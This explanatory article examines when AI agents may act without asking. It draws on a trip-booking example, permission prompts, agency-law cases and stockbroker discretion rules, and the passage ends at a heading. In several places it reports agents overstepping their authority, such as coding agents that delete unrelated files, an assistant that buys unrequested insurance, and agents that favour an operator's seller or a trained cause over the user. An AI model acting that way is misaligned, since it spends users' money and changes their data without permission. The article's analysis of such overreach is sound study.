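# When AI agents may presume a user's permission for actions the user did not request

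## What it means to presume a user's permission

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, carries out tasks for a person by operating other software. It can send emails, edit files, buy things and change a calendar. People give these agents short instructions and expect a finished job, but no instruction lists every step. For each step the user didn't mention, the agent must either assume the user permits it and go ahead, or stop and ask. The person for whom an agent acts is the *principal*, a term from the law on people who act for others. For an AI agent, the principal is usually the user.

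*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual pattern of consent, in which a user consents to an action, somebody performs it, and the consent has then served its purpose. Consent is more complicated with an agent because one request can set off many smaller actions across several services, with retries and fallbacks, while the user is away from the screen.

### Booking a trip to Lisbon

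Suppose a user tells an assistant, "book my trip to the Lisbon conference". Some months ago she connected it to her email and calendar, and it has her payment card details. It could now compare fares, pay for a flight, add the trip to her calendar, buy travel insurance, cancel a meeting that clashes with the conference, or read old emails to find the passport number the airline requires.

*Express authorization* is permission that the principal stated for this action or this kind of action. The user expressly authorized paying for a flight when she asked the agent to book one, since booking requires payment. But she did not say whether she wanted a refundable fare of 340 euros or a fare of 210 euros that could not be changed.

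She did not mention comparing fares, but it would be absurd to ask her about it. *Implied authority* is permission that a reasonable agent would infer from the principal's words, conduct and aims (agency law has its own test for this). *Incidental authority* is the part of implied authority that covers steps that are necessary for the requested task or normally go with it. It includes comparing fares and very probably the calendar entry, since most people who hand over their travel arrangements would expect one.

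It is harder to presume permission for the other steps. A request to book a trip is almost no evidence that she wants insurance, since many travellers go without it. The meeting does clash with the trip, but she might want to move it, join it by phone from Lisbon or miss a conference session. Searching for her passport number may seem to fall under incidental authority because the booking needs the number, but the search is unnecessary because she could type it herself in ten seconds.

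If the assistant takes a step that she neither requested nor approved, it relies on *presumed authorization*, meaning that it treats the action as one she permits. Presumed authorization describes what the agent does, while implied authority describes what her words, conduct and aims support. The assistant presumes her permission both when it adds the calendar entry and when it buys the insurance, but it has implied authority for the first and very little for the second.

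*Overreach* is an action by an agent that exceeds what its principal authorized, whether or not it does harm. Buying the insurance would be overreach even if it paid out after a missed connection. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that fulfill a harmless request but also delete unrelated files or change settings the user never mentioned. They classify this as an authorization problem, distinct from a lack of ability and from attacks in which an outsider plants instructions in text the agent reads.

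How much a wrong presumption matters depends on its consequences. *Stakes* are how costly a mistake would be, and *reversibility* is how fully and cheaply someone can undo the action. For the Lisbon trip they come out roughly like this:

| Possible step | Cost if she did not want it | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing fares | None to speak of | Nothing to undo |
| Adding a calendar entry | A moment's annoyance | One click |
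| Buying insurance | A modest sum | Easy or impossible, depending on the policy |
| Paying for the flight | Hundreds of euros | Depends on the fare |
| Cancelling the clashing meeting | Trouble with colleagues | She can call a new meeting, but everyone has seen the cancellation |
| Reading old emails for the passport number | Exposure of private messages | Impossible |

The mailbox search in the last row is riskier than comparing fares, because nobody can take back what the assistant has read or passed on. This risk is easy to miss because the search changes nothing in the mailbox.

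The right decision can change while the user's words stay the same. In one pair of scenarios from *DelegationBench*, a set of test scenarios for AI agents (Pochampally, 2026), a user asks an agent to tidy up the generated files among her downloads. Her request reasonably covers moving a thumbnail image to the Trash, where she can restore it for 30 days, but does not obviously cover deleting it permanently. In other pairs, the action stays the same and the request changes, so the same calendar edit follows either an instruction to move a meeting to 3 PM or an instruction to look for conflicts and report them. *DelegationBench* also varies whether other people will see the result, which is a large part of why cancelling the Lisbon user's meeting is more delicate than adding an entry to her calendar.

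### How an agent acts, and where someone can stop it

A language model only produces output such as text. To act, it needs *tools*, which are operations that another program can perform, such as running a command in a shell (a program that runs typed commands), opening a web page or sending an email. A *tool call* is the model's request, in a fixed format, for one of these operations. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the cycle in its documentation page *How tool use works*. A developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each accepts. The model names a tool and fills in the inputs. The surrounding program runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then makes another call or finishes. The Lisbon assistant might call a flight-search tool with a city and two dates, receive a list of fares, and call a payment tool with one of them.

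Control over an agent depends on the step between the model's request and its execution, when the program can run the call, refuse it, or hold it and ask the user. A *permission prompt* is the agent's request that the user allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, displays a permission prompt when the model tries to run a project's tests. The user sees the command and can refuse it, allow it once, or allow all commands of that form from then on. The last choice creates a *standing permission*, a rule the user sets in advance to settle future actions of a kind without a prompt. Claude Code itself, rather than the model, enforces these rules. A plain-language instruction such as "ask me before you pay for anything" affects which calls the model tries to make, but it cannot block a call that the model makes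 anyway.

The gap is a limited safeguard. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the operation has usually finished before the call reaches the developer's program. A permission prompt also helps only if the user can tell what she is approving. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that the technical names of tools often fail to convey that a call will spend money, or publish or delete something.

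The ability to block calls also does not determine which calls should be blocked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the access controls of the large cloud providers determine whether an agent can call a service, but not whether the user has authorized a particular call for the task at hand. The Lisbon user connected her mailbox, so the assistant can open every message in it, but that does not mean she intended it to search ten years of messages to book a flight. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may technically do from what the user intended.

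### What can stand behind a presumption

An assistant that goes ahead without asking may be relying on its reading of what the user meant, on a prediction of what she would say if it asked, or on a rule she set earlier. These kinds of support fail in different ways.

When an agent interprets a user's request, it is looking for permission that she did give, though without spelling it out. The evidence is her words, her situation and what people ordinarily want when they ask for a trip. This evidence is weaker when the request is ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, includes the request "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. The agent should ask which one the user intends or lay out the options. Pochampally distinguishes this kind of question, which seeks a missing fact, from a request for permission, because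 an agent can know every fact about an unchangeable 210-euro ticket and still not know whether it may buy it.

Silence is poor evidence of what a person means. The philosopher A. John Simmons's entry "Consent" in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1998) describes tacit consent as consent given through actions or omissions, without an explicit undertaking, in a situation that presents a clear choice. Nobody asked the Lisbon user about insurance, so her silence about it is not a decision.

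The assistant can use other evidence, such as her past choices, to predict what she would say. If she bought insurance for each of her last four trips, it could be fairly confident that she would say yes. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) proposes software that makes such predictions about a user's permission decisions, and adds that a full system would also have to involve the user when the software has low confidence or makes a mistake. Philosophers use the term *hypothetical consent* for what a person would have agreed to. Simmons accepts it as a genuine justification by consent only when it means what real people would have agreed to had they been able, as with an unconscious patient who needs treatment. That condition does not cover a user who can answer a message on her phone.

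Correctly predicting that a user would consent does not give an agent permission, because consent is the exercise of a power, and a power that its holder has not exercised changes nothing. Enoch (2017) takes this objection seriously in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. Enoch uses an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked may still resent finding it gone from the shelf. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can matter where the worry is about treating people against their deepest commitments, but that it cannot replace a decision over which a person should have the last say. Spending the user's money on insurance looks like a decision of that sort.

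A user who sets a rule in advance gives permission for a whole class of actions at once, but the assistant must still decide whether a given action falls into that class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to an act under a certain description of it. Suppose the Lisbon user once told her assistant that it may manage her calendar without asking. Adding the conference dates fits that description. Cancelling a meeting with six other people also fits the words, but she may not have had that in mind, so the assistant has to interpret what she meant. It should also not mistake a habit for a rule. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and not a stable preference, so four clicks on "yes" are at most evidence for predicting her next answer.

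### Needless interruptions and unauthorized acts

An agent commits a *needless interruption* when it asks about something the user would have been content for it to do, and an *unauthorized act*, or overreach, when it acts without her permission. Pochampally measures both because an agent that asks about everything defeats its own purpose, and one that acts without permission can do harm that is hard to undo. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats the choice as a decision problem and lists the drawbacks separately: interrupting the user, questioning her, carrying out the wrong action or rolling it back, and intruding on her privacy.

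Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because the agent cannot tell which of its guesses are wrong and has at best a measure of how sure it is. The *ask threshold* is how sure an agent must be that the user permits an action before it may act without asking. Interface research has a formula for setting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a few months the assistant comes to 100 steps its user did not mention. It is 95% sure that she permits each of 80 steps and 60% sure for each of the other 20, and these figures are accurate. With a threshold of 90%, it acts on the 80 and gets about 4 wrong, and it asks about the 20, where about 12 of the questions are needless. With a threshold of 50%, it asks no questions and commits about 12 unauthorized acts. With a threshold of 99%, it commits no unauthorized acts but asks 100 questions, about 88 of them needless.

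Even that last figure makes the cautious setting look better than it is, because it depends on her reading every question. *Prompt fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to permission prompts as they multiply, until approval becomes automatic. Over a hundred prompts, she may approve a few of the 12 steps she did not want.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better evidence about the user can reduce both, because it leaves the agent with fewer doubtful cases. The agent can also do something between asking and acting. *Proactive Service Agents* gives it four options: stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject. The paper also bars an agent from taking an external action while authorization is unknown, though the agent may still ask for it. That is a sensible minimum, but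 it doesn't specify how reliable a guess must be before the agent can treat authorization as known. *AgentAbstain* also accepts an agent that completes the safe parts of a task and holds back the dangerous one. The Lisbon assistant could compare the fares, fill in everything on the airline's form except the passport number, and send its user a single message about the ticket, the insurance and the clashing meeting.

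## Implied authority in agency law: the painter's helper and the spoiling tomatoes

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as auctioneers, brokers and lawyers. The people they act for, called principals, don't list every step any more than users of AI agents do, so courts have long had to decide which unlisted steps an agent was allowed to take. A contract binds the principal if the agent had authority to sign it. Otherwise, the principal can usually reject it, and the agent may have to cover the loss.

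American courts often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of agency law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. The Restatement contains the best-known modern wording of the test for implied authority, though it is not a statute.

### The test for actual authority

*Actual authority* is authority the principal has given the agent, expressly or by implication. Under section 2.01, an agent has it when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed that the principal wants the agent to act that way. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, this authority covers actions designated or implied by the principal's *manifestations* (words or conduct that convey what the principal wants) and "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives".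 Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands "when the agent determines how to act".

Open Casebook gives the example of a principal who asks someone to drive a package across the country. The driver may buy gasoline on the principal's account because they cannot deliver the package without it, but no reasonable person would think the errand included selling a house. Likewise, an auctioneer may accept bids because the job requires it.

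Implied authority can cover an act without covering every part of it. Suppose a collector hires someone to buy first editions of gaming books. The buyer may sign a purchase agreement, because people normally buy such books that way. But if the seller is a childhood enemy of the collector and adds a clause sending any claim over the seller's old bullying to private arbitration, the buyer has no authority to accept that clause, because it has nothing to do with buying books. Similarly, in *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, and the court held that he lacked authority. AI agents often face this problem when they click through web forms. The Lisbon assistant may accept the airline's conditions for the ticket it buys, but if the same page has a box that enrols the user in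 a paid travel club, the assistant needs separate grounds for presuming permission to tick it.

The test looks at the situation from the agent's side. A principal's unspoken wish does not limit the agent, since the agent cannot act on a wish that nobody conveyed. A sincere belief does not give the agent authority either if the belief is unreasonable. Under Section 2.02, if the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning governs, however odd it is. If the agent doesn't know, the words are read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand them. So if a user always says "clean up" when she means "archive", an assistant that has learned this cannot use the ordinary meaning of the phrase to justify deleting something.

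A reasonable person also considers the context, including any circumstances of which the agent has notice and the agent's duty to act in the principal's interest. The idea of notice is awkward to apply to software. A human travel agent has notice of what the client has told her and perhaps of what is in the file, but the Lisbon assistant can open every message in the user's mailbox, including one in which the user tells a friend that she may skip the conference. It would be strange for the law to treat the assistant as having notice of everything it could have looked up, and doing so would reward mailbox searches that the user may never have wanted. It seems more sensible to treat it as having notice of what it has retrieved and whatever a careful person would have checked before spending money.

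The test applies at the time the agent decides how to act. If the fare drops by 80 euros the day after the assistant buys the ticket, the purchase doesn't become unauthorized. But an instruction from Monday may no longer support a purchase on Wednesday if the user wrote on Tuesday that her plans were uncertain.

Whether an agent's understanding is reasonable depends on the job, and custom fills in much of the detail. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who must send a document by overnight mail but hasn't been told which service to use. The agent may choose one. Now suppose the principal sets a limit of $100 and wants delivery by 10 a.m. The postal service charges $75 but has been unreliable lately, and UPS charges $95. An agent who picks UPS has probably acted reasonably and within authority, but one who spends $150 has not, and may have to pay the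 extra $50.

Past dealings are good evidence of what the principal wants, but they do not widen an explicit limit. LawLibrary, a South African legal database, summarizes an 1880 case in which a firm told its brokers to sell no more than 1,000 sacks of meal and to take no less than 27 shillings a sack. The brokers sold 1,500 sacks at 26 shillings and sixpence. They had handled several similar sales for the firm before, and the buyer sued when the firm refused to recognize this one. The court held that those earlier sales did not give the brokers a general power to act for the firm, so it could repudiate the deal. (Stockbrokers today work under more specific rules on discretion.)

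### The painter's helper

Past dealings helped the agent in *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* (Court of Appeals of Kentucky, 1990). In 1986 the elders of a church decided to hire a member, Bill Hogan, to paint the inside of the building, and to have another member, Gary Petty, assist him if he needed help. An elder, Dr. David Waggoner, offered Hogan the job and apparently did not mention a helper. The church had let Hogan hire his brother Sam on earlier jobs.

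Hogan painted alone until he reached the baptistry, which was high and difficult to paint. He went to Waggoner's office to talk about a helper. They discussed Petty, who Waggoner apparently said was hard to reach. Nobody told Hogan that he had to use Petty. On December 14 Hogan offered the work to Sam, who accepted and started the next day. Half an hour after Sam started, a leg of his ladder broke, and he fell and broke his left arm. The elders learned about Sam only after the accident.

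Sam claimed workers' compensation. Kentucky's statute covered employees, and it covered their helpers if the employer knew of them or could legally be treated as knowing. The claim therefore depended largely on whether Bill had authority to hire his brother. The state's old compensation board ruled against Sam, a new board reversed that decision, and the court upheld the new board.

The court's definition of implied authority does not fit its result very well. It defined implied authority as actual authority "which the principal actually intended the agent to possess", proved from the circumstances and including the powers practically necessary for the job. But the elders had intended Hogan to use Petty, so if their actual intention had decided the matter, Sam should have lost. The court then asked something closer to the Restatement's question, which is whether the agent reasonably believed,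 because of the principal's present or past conduct, that the principal wished him to act in this way. Hogan had good reason to believe that.

The court called earlier similar practice one of the most important factors. The church had let Hogan hire his brother or others whenever he needed help, and nobody told him that this had changed. The task also supported his authority to hire someone, since one person could not paint the whole interior. The court thought it would be very unfair to Sam, who had relied on his brother's word, to deny that authority afterwards. It added that the church treasurer had paid for Sam's half hour of work.

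The case is a somewhat generous precedent for implied authority. The judges noted a trend in favour of compensating injured workers, and said that the line between implied authority and authority that merely appears to exist doesn't matter when an outsider would suffer loss. Sam's reliance is a reason for the church to bear the cost of his accident, but it is not evidence of what Bill reasonably believed about the elders. The court also took the conversation in Waggoner's office as a sign that Bill could hire anyone he liked, although the facts it described were only that Petty was hard to reach and that Waggoner imposed no condition. If Sam had not broken his arm, a court might have asked why Bill didn't mention his brother when he was already discussing helpers with an elder.

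The court's factors allow a reasonable guess about similar cases it did not have to decide. Suppose Waggoner had told Hogan to hire Petty and nobody else. Hiring Sam would have exceeded Hogan's authority, however often Sam had helped before, because an agent cannot reasonably believe that a principal wants something the principal has just ruled out. If Hogan could not find Petty, he would have had to go back to Waggoner before hiring someone else.

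Suppose Waggoner had said nothing about Petty, but a friend in the congregation had told Hogan what the elders had decided. Hogan might have doubted the rumour, but he could no longer have claimed that the elders' silence meant the old practice still applied. He could easily have checked, so continuing the practice would look less reasonable.

If this had been Hogan's first job for the church, he would probably still have had incidental authority to hire somebody, because the high walls required a second person. His choice of Sam would have been harder to defend, because the only name that had come up was Petty's. If Hogan had done the earlier jobs but could have managed this one alone, he could have relied only on the past practice of hiring help when he needed it. That practice did not include using church funds to pay a helper so he could finish sooner, hiring five helpers, or paying Sam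 double.

The court also recorded, but gave no weight to, a change in who governed the church. The whole congregation had governed it during the earlier jobs, but by 1986 the elders did. One decision-maker's tolerance of a practice is not very strong evidence of what another wants. The court in effect expected the elders to announce the change, which was fair, since they could have done so in one sentence.

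An AI assistant that has booked an airport taxi for each of its user's last five trips is in roughly Hogan's position. The reasoning in *Hogan* supports booking a taxi for the next trip, even if she has decided to take the train but hasn't told the assistant. But this depends on her having known about the earlier taxis, as the church knew about Hogan's helpers and allowed them. If a user never saw what her agent did on previous tasks, her failure to object isn't evidence of permission. Agents do many things that users are unlikely to notice, such as reading files or changing a setting.

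### The spoiling tomatoes

Unlike Hogan, who had a job to finish and a practice to follow, a carrier whose cargo is rotting may have no instruction or habit that covers the situation. In *B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company* (1920), an English case that lawyers usually cite from a 1921 law report, three Court of Appeal judges considered whether a carrier could sell perishable goods after a delay.

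According to a law student's essay, LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law* (2018), the railway company agreed to carry Springer's tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London, by ship to Weymouth and then by train. Bad weather delayed the ship for three days. When it arrived, the railway's workers were on strike, and casual labourers unloaded the tomatoes after another two days. Some had gone bad by then. The company decided that the load could not reach Covent Garden market in a saleable condition and sold it without contacting Springer.

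Springer won damages. The company had no authority to sell because it could have asked him for instructions when the ship arrived at Weymouth and did not. The decision was his and he had time to make it, so the company was liable even though the tomatoes were spoiling, it may well have got a fair price for them, and he might have agreed to the sale. Asking a principal can also reveal options the agent doesn't know about. Springer might have had a buyer near Weymouth, or a carter who could fetch the load.

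Selling stranded fruit was not unusual at the time. Hansard (1920), the record of debates in the British Parliament, contains a member's complaint about apples and pears from Kent that the railways failed to deliver during the strike of September 1919. The Ministry of Food sold the fruit on behalf of the railway companies, at what the member called a great loss to the grower. The government replied that delivery had been impossible. That explains why someone had to deal with the fruit, but it leaves open whether anyone could have asked the grower first, the point on which Springer won.

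The railway needed a doctrine called *agency of necessity*, under which a person who looks after someone else's property in an emergency may bind the owner without the owner's permission. Thomson Reuters' *Operation of law* (2021), a chapter in an Australian textbook, lists four conditions. The owner must have entrusted the property to that person, the action must be a real commercial necessity, contacting the owner must be impossible or extraordinarily difficult, and the person must act in good faith in the owner's interest. Vollans, in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, traces the doctrine to ships' masters in foreign ports, who could sell cargo or pledge the ship when they needed money for the voyage and could not get instructions from home.

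Other claims of necessity failed because different conditions were missing. In *Prager v. Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924), which LawTeacher also summarizes, a Romanian merchant had bought furs from a London firm and paid most of the price when the First World War cut him off. The firm couldn't reach him, but the furs would not spoil, their value was rising, and he was willing to wait until the war ended. When the firm sold them, the court found neither necessity nor good faith. In *Sachs v. Miklos* (1948), someone storing another person's furniture sold it after storing it became inconvenient. This did not count as necessity either, because the sale was not urgent.

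The railway in *Great Northern Railway v. Swaffield* (1874) did better. It delivered a horse to a station, but nobody was there to collect it, so the stationmaster sent it to a stable. The railway later paid the stable's charges and recovered the money from the owner. Stabling the horse kept it in good condition and, unlike selling it, left the owner free to decide what to do with it.

Courts have kept agency of necessity narrow because it makes people liable for deals they never agreed to. Lord Justice Bowen said in 1886, in a passage Vollans quotes, that "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". *Authority and Necessity in the Law of Agency* says courts have been markedly reluctant to extend necessity beyond its recognized categories, and finds its theoretical basis unclear even where the parties already have an agency contract. In the House of Lords case *China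 Pacific SA v Food Corpn of India (The Winson)* (1982), Lord Simon favoured confining the term to disputes over whether the person holding the goods could bind the owner to a contract with an outsider. The ordinary law on looking after other people's goods could usually settle a dispute over who pays for storage.

*Understanding Agency* (2019) treats the principal's manifestation of will and the need to protect the principal's interests as separate reasons for an agent's power, which seems right. On that view, agency of necessity rests on the need to protect the owner's interests, not on a guess that the owner would have agreed. The stationmaster did not have to guess the horse owner's preferences, because the horse needed food and shelter whoever owned it. The doctrine is therefore of little use to an agent that has only a good prediction of what its principal would say.

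### When the user is asleep

American law has a broader rule for emergencies. According to Vollans, some jurisdictions extend implied authority in an emergency instead of relying on a special doctrine. Section 47 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) takes this approach. It applies when, after the principal has authorized the agent, something unforeseen happens that the authorization doesn't provide for and the agent cannot practicably communicate with the principal. Unless the two have agreed otherwise, the agent may then do what the agent reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in the agent's charge.

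Section 47 is easier to satisfy than the English doctrine. Communication with the principal must be impracticable, which may not mean extraordinarily difficult, and the agent need only reasonably believe that the action is necessary. But the section applies only to existing agents, and only to the interests that the principal entrusted to them.

Suppose the Lisbon user asks her assistant in the evening to watch her booking, then goes to bed. At 2 a.m. the airline cancels her flight. It offers passengers seats on another flight at no extra cost until 4 a.m., and only a few are left. Under Section 47, the assistant has a decent argument for taking a seat. She would suffer a substantial loss without one, the trip is in its charge, and taking a free seat that she can give up later resembles putting the horse in a stable. Buying a new ticket on another airline for 600 euros is closer to selling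 the tomatoes.

The assistant would still have to try to reach her, and a sleeping person with a phone beside the bed is much easier to contact than a ship's owner was a century and a half ago. If the assistant could ring the phone, sending a message that she won't see until morning may not count as a serious attempt. How much effort the law would expect at 2 a.m. is uncertain, and probably depends on how large the loss is. Waking her seems reasonable if she would otherwise miss a conference, but hardly if she would only lose an aisle seat.

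Her sleep is also predictable. Section 47 deals with unforeseen situations, and anyone who leaves an agent running overnight can foresee being unavailable. A well-designed assistant would ask at bedtime whether it may rebook if the airline cancels, how much it may spend, and whether it may phone her. If the developer didn't design it to ask, the later claim that nobody could reach her is less convincing. A coding agent that sends a permission prompt at midnight and carries on after ten minutes without an answer raises a similar problem, because the lack of an answer shows only that the user is away.

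Section 47 allows an agent to act to prevent a loss, but not to seize an opportunity. If a cheaper fare appears at 3 a.m. and expires at 4, the user who misses it is no worse off than when she went to bed, so the emergency rule doesn't apply and the assistant must find authority in her original request. Under the same distinction, an agent that maintains a website and finds the disk nearly full at night could move old log files to other storage and leave the user a note. Deleting the files would go further than necessary, because moving them frees the same space and the user could not recover them once deleted.

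Vollans suggests that the strict test of whether the action was necessary now limits agency of necessity more than phones and email do. For AI agents, both the necessity of the action and the inability to reach the user matter, because an agent can work through hundreds of steps in an hour and could easily treat every delay as an emergency. Most delays lose the user only time. That loss is real, but neither the railway's inconvenience nor the furniture keeper's was enough to justify a sale.

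### Apparent authority and ratification

A principal may have to honour a deal that the agent had no permission to make. *Apparent authority* arises when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Riedl and Desai give the example of an employee with the title of vice president of operations, a business card and a company purchase order. A seller may rely on these and hold the company to a large contract, even if the company had privately forbidden the employee to sign it. The rule protects outsiders but doesn't give the employee permission, so the company can still hold the employee responsible.

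This matters for AI agents because a successful transaction can look like proof of permission. When the Lisbon user connects her payment card and the airline accepts it, the airline has some reason to think the purchase is hers, but that doesn't mean the assistant had reason to think she wanted the ticket.

*Ratification* occurs when a principal accepts an unauthorized act afterwards. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), a case from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), a principal repudiated a purchase that an agent had made for him without authority. The seller insisted on the contract, and the agent then took delivery of some of the goods and shipped them to the principal, who dealt with them and accounted to the seller at the contract price. The court held that his conduct ratified the purchase despite his earlier refusal.

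A user who finds an unrequested insurance policy in her inbox and makes a claim on it has probably ratified the purchase too. If she merely fails to cancel it, her conduct is harder to interpret, since she may not have seen the policy or may have given up on the cancellation form. Either way, ratification comes too late to guide the assistant, which needs grounds for presuming her permission when it buys the policy. Hoping she will put up with the result doesn't provide them. The church treasurer's payment for Sam's half hour of work also looks a little like ratification, and the court mentioned it in passing, but Bill's authority rested on what he knew when he hired his brother.

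### What changes when the agent is software

So far, the word "agent" has covered both a painter and a computer program, but the law treats them differently. Under the Restatement, an agency relationship requires the principal's assent and the agent's agreement to act for the principal and under the principal's control. Riedl and Desai point out that software does not agree to anything. A human agent who exceeds the principal's authority may also be financially liable and may even face criminal penalties, whereas a program has no money or reputation to protect. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

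An AI agent has no legal authority of its own. When it buys or deletes something, courts look for a person or company responsible for the act, which might be the user, the business that runs the service or the developer of the model. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable when its customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer. The user's own rights also limit what the agent may do, since she cannot give it permission to enter systems that belong to other people.

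In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) conclude that lawyers should not apply agency law directly to software. They propose treating it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then looking for technical ways to satisfy it. Many of these already exist in the programming interfaces that online services use to accept requests from other programs. For example, a shop's interface can require proof of identity and payment before it completes an order.

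This argument is persuasive for explicit limits. If a courier service's interface or the agent's own payment tool enforces the $100 limit, the $150 shipment never goes out, whereas agency law can only make a human agent pay the $50 afterwards. The limits of implied authority are harder to enforce this way, because a payment check, like the cloud providers' access controls, cannot test whether the user wants the purchase. Riedl and Desai note that a purchase above the user's credit limit would fail. This is true but not very reassuring, since most people's credit limits are far above what they would let an assistant spend without asking. No payment check applies to the coding agents that Qu and colleagues describe, which delete unrelated files.

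To fill the gap, Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with *value alignment*, the effort to make an AI system act in line with human values when its instructions are incomplete. Developers typically train a model on examples of preferred responses, then adjust it using judgments of its output by people or other models, aiming to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai think this training makes a model better at inferring the unstated parts of a request, and so makes overt harm from an innocent request increasingly unlikely.

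They give no experiment for that claim, and one weakness of the comparison is that value alignment instils general habits that apply to all users, while implied authority depends on what one principal conveyed about one task. An assistant that buys sensible travel insurance is trying to help, has told no lies and has harmed nobody in the ordinary sense, yet it has spent money without permission. A model could therefore do very well on all three of the developers' criteria and still overreach regularly. It would also need to consider what this user has said and done that supports this step.

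Riedl and Desai focus on a different gap, loyalty. A human agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not profit secretly from the job. They imagine a user who asks for a product for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 but buys it from another seller at $450, because the agent's operator has a deal with that seller. The user got what she asked for within her budget, and may never learn about the cheaper offer. In another example, the agent pays more because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the model was trained to favour but the user never mentioned. They propose that developers train agents to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they represent.

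The same examples suggest why the word "agent" can mislead consumers. Someone who hires an estate agent or a lawyer can expect that person to owe them certain duties, and can sue if they break them. A shopper might wrongly expect the same duties and the same right to sue from a product with "agent" in its name. In 1897 the English judge Lord Herschell complained that people constantly misuse the word, and that it is misleading when applied to someone whose role does not create the obligations of agency. Desai and Riedl also worry that applying the legal idea of an agent as a person's representative to software helps those who want to argue that software has reached, or will reach, general intelligence or even consciousness.

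These objections count against treating a program as a party to a legal relationship, but they do less to weaken the Restatement's test as a standard for judging what the program did. The requirement that the agent honestly believed it had permission is hard to apply to a model, because it is unclear what a model's belief would be. The requirement that the belief be reasonable is easier to apply, because one can take the instructions and messages the assistant had at the time and ask what a reasonable person in its place would have understood the user to want. In *Hogan*, the person who claimed that the authority existed had the burden of proving it. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a company defending a presumed purchase would have to produce the request, earlier purchases the user knew about, or some other sign from her that supports it.

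## Stockbrokers who trade without asking: the rules on discretion

In *Hogan* and the tomato case, judges had to decide afterwards whether an agent should have asked. American regulators try to settle that question for stockbrokers before anyone trades. A broker may decide on trades in a customer's account without asking her only if she has granted that power, called *discretion*, in writing beforehand. The broker needs this written grant even when it is reasonable to believe she would approve.

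### Why brokers get so little room

Stockbrokers have traditionally earned a commission on each trade, even a pointless one. Bill Hogan, by contrast, gained help that his job required. If a customer mentions that she has been thinking about oil companies, a broker who is short of commissions may take this as an order, perhaps sincerely. Implied authority depends on how a reasonable agent would understand the principal, which is a weak check on a broker who earns more when he misunderstands the customer.

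Small commissions add up. Suppose a broker makes two trades a week in a $40,000 account and charges $50 for each. The customer pays $5,200 a year in commissions, so her investments must grow by 13% before she earns anything. Lawyers call trading that is too frequent for the customer's goals *churning*, and the website Securities Lawyer 101 describes it as an abuse of control over her account. Many brokers no longer charge small investors a commission on shares, but trading firms often pay those brokers for sending them orders, so the brokers still earn more when they make more trades.

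Customers also have a motive to misremember. A customer who discussed shares with her broker will gladly agree that she ordered them if the price has since doubled, but if it has halved, she may honestly recall only a chat. A court applying the test of implied authority would have to reconstruct the phone call from two people who each stand to gain from their own version. A signed document therefore protects the honest broker as well as the customer.

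### Written permission and a supervisor's signature

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms and their brokers. Its current rule on discretion, *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, requires the customer to give one or more stated individuals written authorization in advance. The firm must then accept the account in writing, through a partner, officer or manager it has designated for the purpose. Once the broker starts trading, the firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the account at frequent intervals.

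The reviewer looks for trades that are excessive in size or frequency, given the customer's resources and the character of the account. The rule prohibits such trades even if all the signatures are in order. So a customer who lets her broker choose her investments has not agreed to unlimited trading. She has also not agreed to let his colleague take over when he goes on holiday, because the authorization names individuals.

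The agency cases have no requirement like the firm's acceptance. Hogan needed only the church's permission, but a discretionary account needs a manager's agreement even when the customer and the broker both want it. The manager can refuse, for example because the customer doesn't seem to understand what she is signing or because the broker has attracted complaints.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, also has a rule on discretionary trading. *§ 240.15c1-7 Discretionary accounts*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, classes excessive trading in a discretionary account as a fraudulent practice. It treats a discretionary trade the same way if the broker doesn't immediately record the customer's name, the security, the amount, the price, and the date and time, presumably because a broker who fills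 in the names at the end of the day can give the trades that went well to a favourite customer.

The requirement for written permission comes from FINRA, not from the SEC rule. FINRA's Rule 3260 last changed in May 2019, and the SEC rule dates from 1976. In a 2015 notice, FINRA discussed a draft that would have regrouped the requirements, but the current text keeps the older arrangement. The changes in 2025 and 2026 that came closest to the subject were guidance. FINRA (2026) lists among its recent work answers to questions about discretionary transactions in direct participation programs, which are partnerships that pass their income and tax consequences on to investors. FINRA also issued guidance on when a customer's silence can count as consent, which matters below.

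### "When you think the price is right"

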